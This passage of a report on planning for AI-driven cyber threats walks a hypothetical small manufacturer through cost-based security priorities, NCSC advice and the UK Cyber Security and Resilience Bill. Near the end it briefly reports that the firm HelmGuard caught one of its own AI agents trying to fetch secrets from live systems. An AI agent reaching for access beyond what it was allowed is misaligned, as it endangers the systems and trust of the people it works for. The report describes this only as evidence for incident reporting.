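AISI's report is better evidence than OpenAI's announcement because AISI is independent of OpenAI, but the report came nearly three months after the model's release. The announcement gave more warning, but OpenAI sets its own threshold and judges when a model has reached it. Planners could reasonably take cheap measures after the announcement and wait for the independent result before buying anything expensive.

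Triggers should also depend on results rather than the names of new models. AISI notes that a later version of the same model can be noticeably more capable, as happened with Mythos Preview, so a planner who watches only for new releases could miss an important change.

No event in the table gives two years' warning. Triggers therefore suit work that takes hours or months, but Alder can't use one to decide when to start replacing its control system. It has to either start before the evidence is complete or accept that the old system will still be running when attackers improve.

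### Measures that pay at any pace

Some measures are worth their cost even if AI stops improving tomorrow. A simple way to identify them is to calculate how likely a break-in has to be before a measure pays for itself. If the measure costs C a year and avoids a loss of B in a break-in, the break-even chance per year is:

C / B

Suppose doing without remote printing costs Alder £2,000 a year in inconvenience and would avoid a £200,000 loss from a break-in. This is worthwhile if the chance of such a break-in is above 1% a year. A night-time monitoring service might cost £30,000 a year and avoid £150,000 of that loss, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%.

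If Alder puts its current risk at 8%, it should close the print server now, and no plausible doubling time would change that decision. Monitoring is not yet worth the money, but it would be if the risk rose two and a half times, to 20%. Setting a trigger for buying monitoring makes sense, provided Alder has already chosen the service and can start it within weeks.

These figures are invented, and a real firm would struggle to estimate its own risk within a factor of two. The method is still useful because many decisions don't need that much precision. Here, any estimate between 1% and 20% leads to the same two answers.

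### The NCSC's advice of December 2026

The NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to review it, Help Net Security reports. He published this advice on the same day the Zero Energy results came out.

According to Diario TI, Haigh also wants organisations to review their accepted risks, the known weaknesses they have decided to live with. This may be the most useful part of the advice. If Alder accepted the open print server in 2023 because nobody would spend days attacking a furniture maker, that reason no longer holds, even though the server hasn't changed.

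The 2025 cut-off is only a rough guide. An analysis from February 2026 predates Mythos Preview, ARTEX and the PaperCut campaign, so it probably needs review too.

Haigh's other recommendations are more familiar. Organisations should remove internet access that nobody needs, know who owns each exposed system, and watch those systems continuously. They should replace or disconnect exposed equipment that they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that an intruder may already be in it. He also recommends protected administrator accounts, tested backups, rehearsals, and passkeys, which replace passwords with a login tied to a device.

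In Diario TI's account, the advice to patch within hours applies to systems that have to stay exposed. This makes it more realistic for a firm with one technician. If Alder first reduces its exposed systems from ten to two, its technician has only two to patch that urgently.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh accepts that none of this is new. He says the necessary tools and standards already exist, but the urgency has changed.

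### Help for smaller firms

In an open letter earlier in 2026, the UK government told business leaders to prepare for AI capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year. It recommended a code of practice for boards, the NCSC's free Early Warning service, and Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for protection against the most common attacks, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

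Early Warning is an easy choice for a firm like Alder because it is free and takes little time. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected break-ins in the year to August 2026. A £2.4 million fund also offers smaller firms 75% off a new Cyber Essentials certificate.

The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* adds that a firm should have a response plan and test it. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* cites a survey by the manufacturers' organisation Make UK, in which 30% of manufacturers had suffered an incident in their own business or supply chain within a year, and only half had a plan for responding to one.

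### A plan for Alder Joinery

| Time | What Alder does | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| In the next few hours | Take the print server off the internet, check it for intruders, list the other exposed systems, install their waiting fixes, join Early Warning and decide who may disconnect a server at night | Worthwhile at any pace |
| By the end of February 2027 | Test the backups, separate the office from the factory, protect the administrator accounts, review accepted risks and apply for Cyber Essentials | Open models could match Astra from January |
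| By December 2028 | Replace the factory's control system and every computer that no longer gets fixes | The work takes two years, so it has to start now |

The technician could plausibly spend two days a week on this work, or 24 days in a 12-week quarter. Testing the backups might take three days, separating the networks eight, protecting accounts four, reviewing risks two and certification five. That makes 22 days and leaves two for problems, which is probably too few. If something has to wait, it should be certification, since the protection comes from the work being certified.

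The backups come first because a tested copy would let Alder recover if an attacker locked every file in January, even if none of the other work had been done. Separating the office network from the factory network comes next because it protects the old control system for most of the two years before its replacement arrives.

Alder should also write the expected changes into its contract for the new control system. The supplier could agree to provide security fixes for the equipment's whole working life and to meet every three months to review the requirements. Suppliers charge for uncertainty, but this will probably be cheaper than renegotiating the whole contract halfway through.

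Two events would change the schedule. If an open-weight model matches Astra, Alder starts the night-time monitoring service it has already chosen. If a model breaks into a cyber range defended by a competent human security team, Alder reconsiders how much it can rely on people to notice an intruder in time, and replaces sooner whatever would do the most damage if compromised.

A hospital would follow the same order but would have less freedom to disconnect systems. An attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for the NHS, forced the cancellation of about 11,000 appointments and cost an estimated £32.7 million, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A hospital therefore needs a plan for getting blood test results without its usual supplier, and staff need to practise it.

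### The case for doing less

Much of the alarm comes from companies that profit from it. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* describes the gap between well-defended and poorly defended organisations as both a responsibility and a "market opportunity". A security supplier quoted in Professional Security's *RUSI Annual Security Lecture 2026, comment* complains that defence is "too often budget constrained", but suppliers of most products could say the same about what they sell.

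Sceptics can also point out that attackers still use ordinary methods. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misused accounts or remote services. The NCSC found no case in which AI had enabled a new class of attack. On that evidence, sceptics could argue that a firm with a small budget should fix its passwords and ignore forecasts about AI.

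The incident counts also give them some support. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in its 2026 review, down from 204 in the previous one, although capability grew quickly in between. Ransom payments fell for the second year running in 2025, to about $820 million, and fewer than 30% of victims paid, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026).

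This supports fixing basic weaknesses before buying expensive AI products, but it does little to justify keeping to the old schedule, because agents can search for those familiar weaknesses with little effort and in large numbers. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames a possible surge in incidents on flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long.

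The reassuring counts are also old. The NCSC's reporting year ended on 31 August 2026, the day the PaperCut attacker began work, and the ransom figures cover 2025. The steep fall in significant incidents might partly reflect a change in how the NCSC classifies them. Burnham's statement about November suggests a worse situation, though he gave no totals.

Limited money is the strongest objection. Horne's answer to executives who ask when they will be done investing in security is "never". He is right that attackers will keep adapting, but his answer doesn't help Alder decide what to leave out. The break-even calculation does help with that, and for now it supports the sceptics on night-time monitoring. The measures it favours immediately, such as closing the print server, mostly take staff time and cause some inconvenience.

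### What governments could require

A firm has little reason to consider how its weak security harms others. Laws can change that, and can also require victims to share information that would help the next target. Britain's main attempt is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced on 12 November 2025. It would extend existing rules for essential services to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. Serious breaches could bring penalties based on turnover, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025).

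Organisations covered by the bill would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Some providers would also have to tell affected customers. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) says the duty would extend to incidents that threaten a system's security without immediately disrupting a service. This matters for attacks by AI agents because an intruder may have a foothold before it disrupts anything.

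A 24-hour reporting deadline is too long to stop a fast campaign. The PaperCut attacker began the full campaign less than 14 hours after the first break-in. Even if the first victim had noticed at once, a report sent at the deadline would have arrived more than ten hours into that campaign. The report could still have helped the organisations attacked later. Over time, reports would show how often attackers use agents and how far they get, which planners now have to infer from a few exposed servers.

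The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026. The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. The horizon would have grown three- to sevenfold in the 13 months since the bill's introduction, based on AISI's two rates. The government added a provision about AI incidents only on 19 October, and Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further regulations and a consultation with industry will follow. Leaving details to regulations makes the law quicker to update but reduces Parliament's scrutiny.

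The AI provision lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. In *Cyber security*, Miller argues that the provision would not capture near misses, which companies would report voluntarily if at all. His company, HelmGuard, found one of its agents trying to fetch secrets from live systems. HelmGuard's defences stopped the attempt, so there was no incident to report. HelmGuard has a commercial interest in the subject, but near misses would be useful early evidence for the triggers that planners need.

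Others object to how few organisations the rules would cover. According to ITPro, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in October that the duty to report might fall only on victims, not AI companies. Lord Birt told the Lords that the bill covered only 12 infrastructure sectors, and he proposed a single regulator that could recommend more. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government has rejected that model. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

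The bill probably doesn't cover Alder, but it might cover a company that manages Alder's computers. Larger customers may also put similar requirements in their contracts. Alder could ask for some of the same protection without waiting for Parliament, for example by requiring its IT supplier to report any intrusion within 24 hours.

A separate measure would affect hospitals more directly. On 3 December, the government announced plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to require medium and large businesses to report ransomware attacks. It also promised £90 million to help smaller businesses use the NCSC's services, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. Details are due in a National Cyber Action Plan later in December.

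The ban may not deter many attackers. Some participants in a 2025 workshop at the defence think tank RUSI doubted it would, because most criminals are opportunistic and probably less than a tenth of victims worldwide are British. An agent that attacks every exposed server it finds would be even less likely to check whether the owner is allowed to pay. A hospital should therefore assume that attacks will continue after the ban takes effect, and make sure by then that it can restore its systems without paying.
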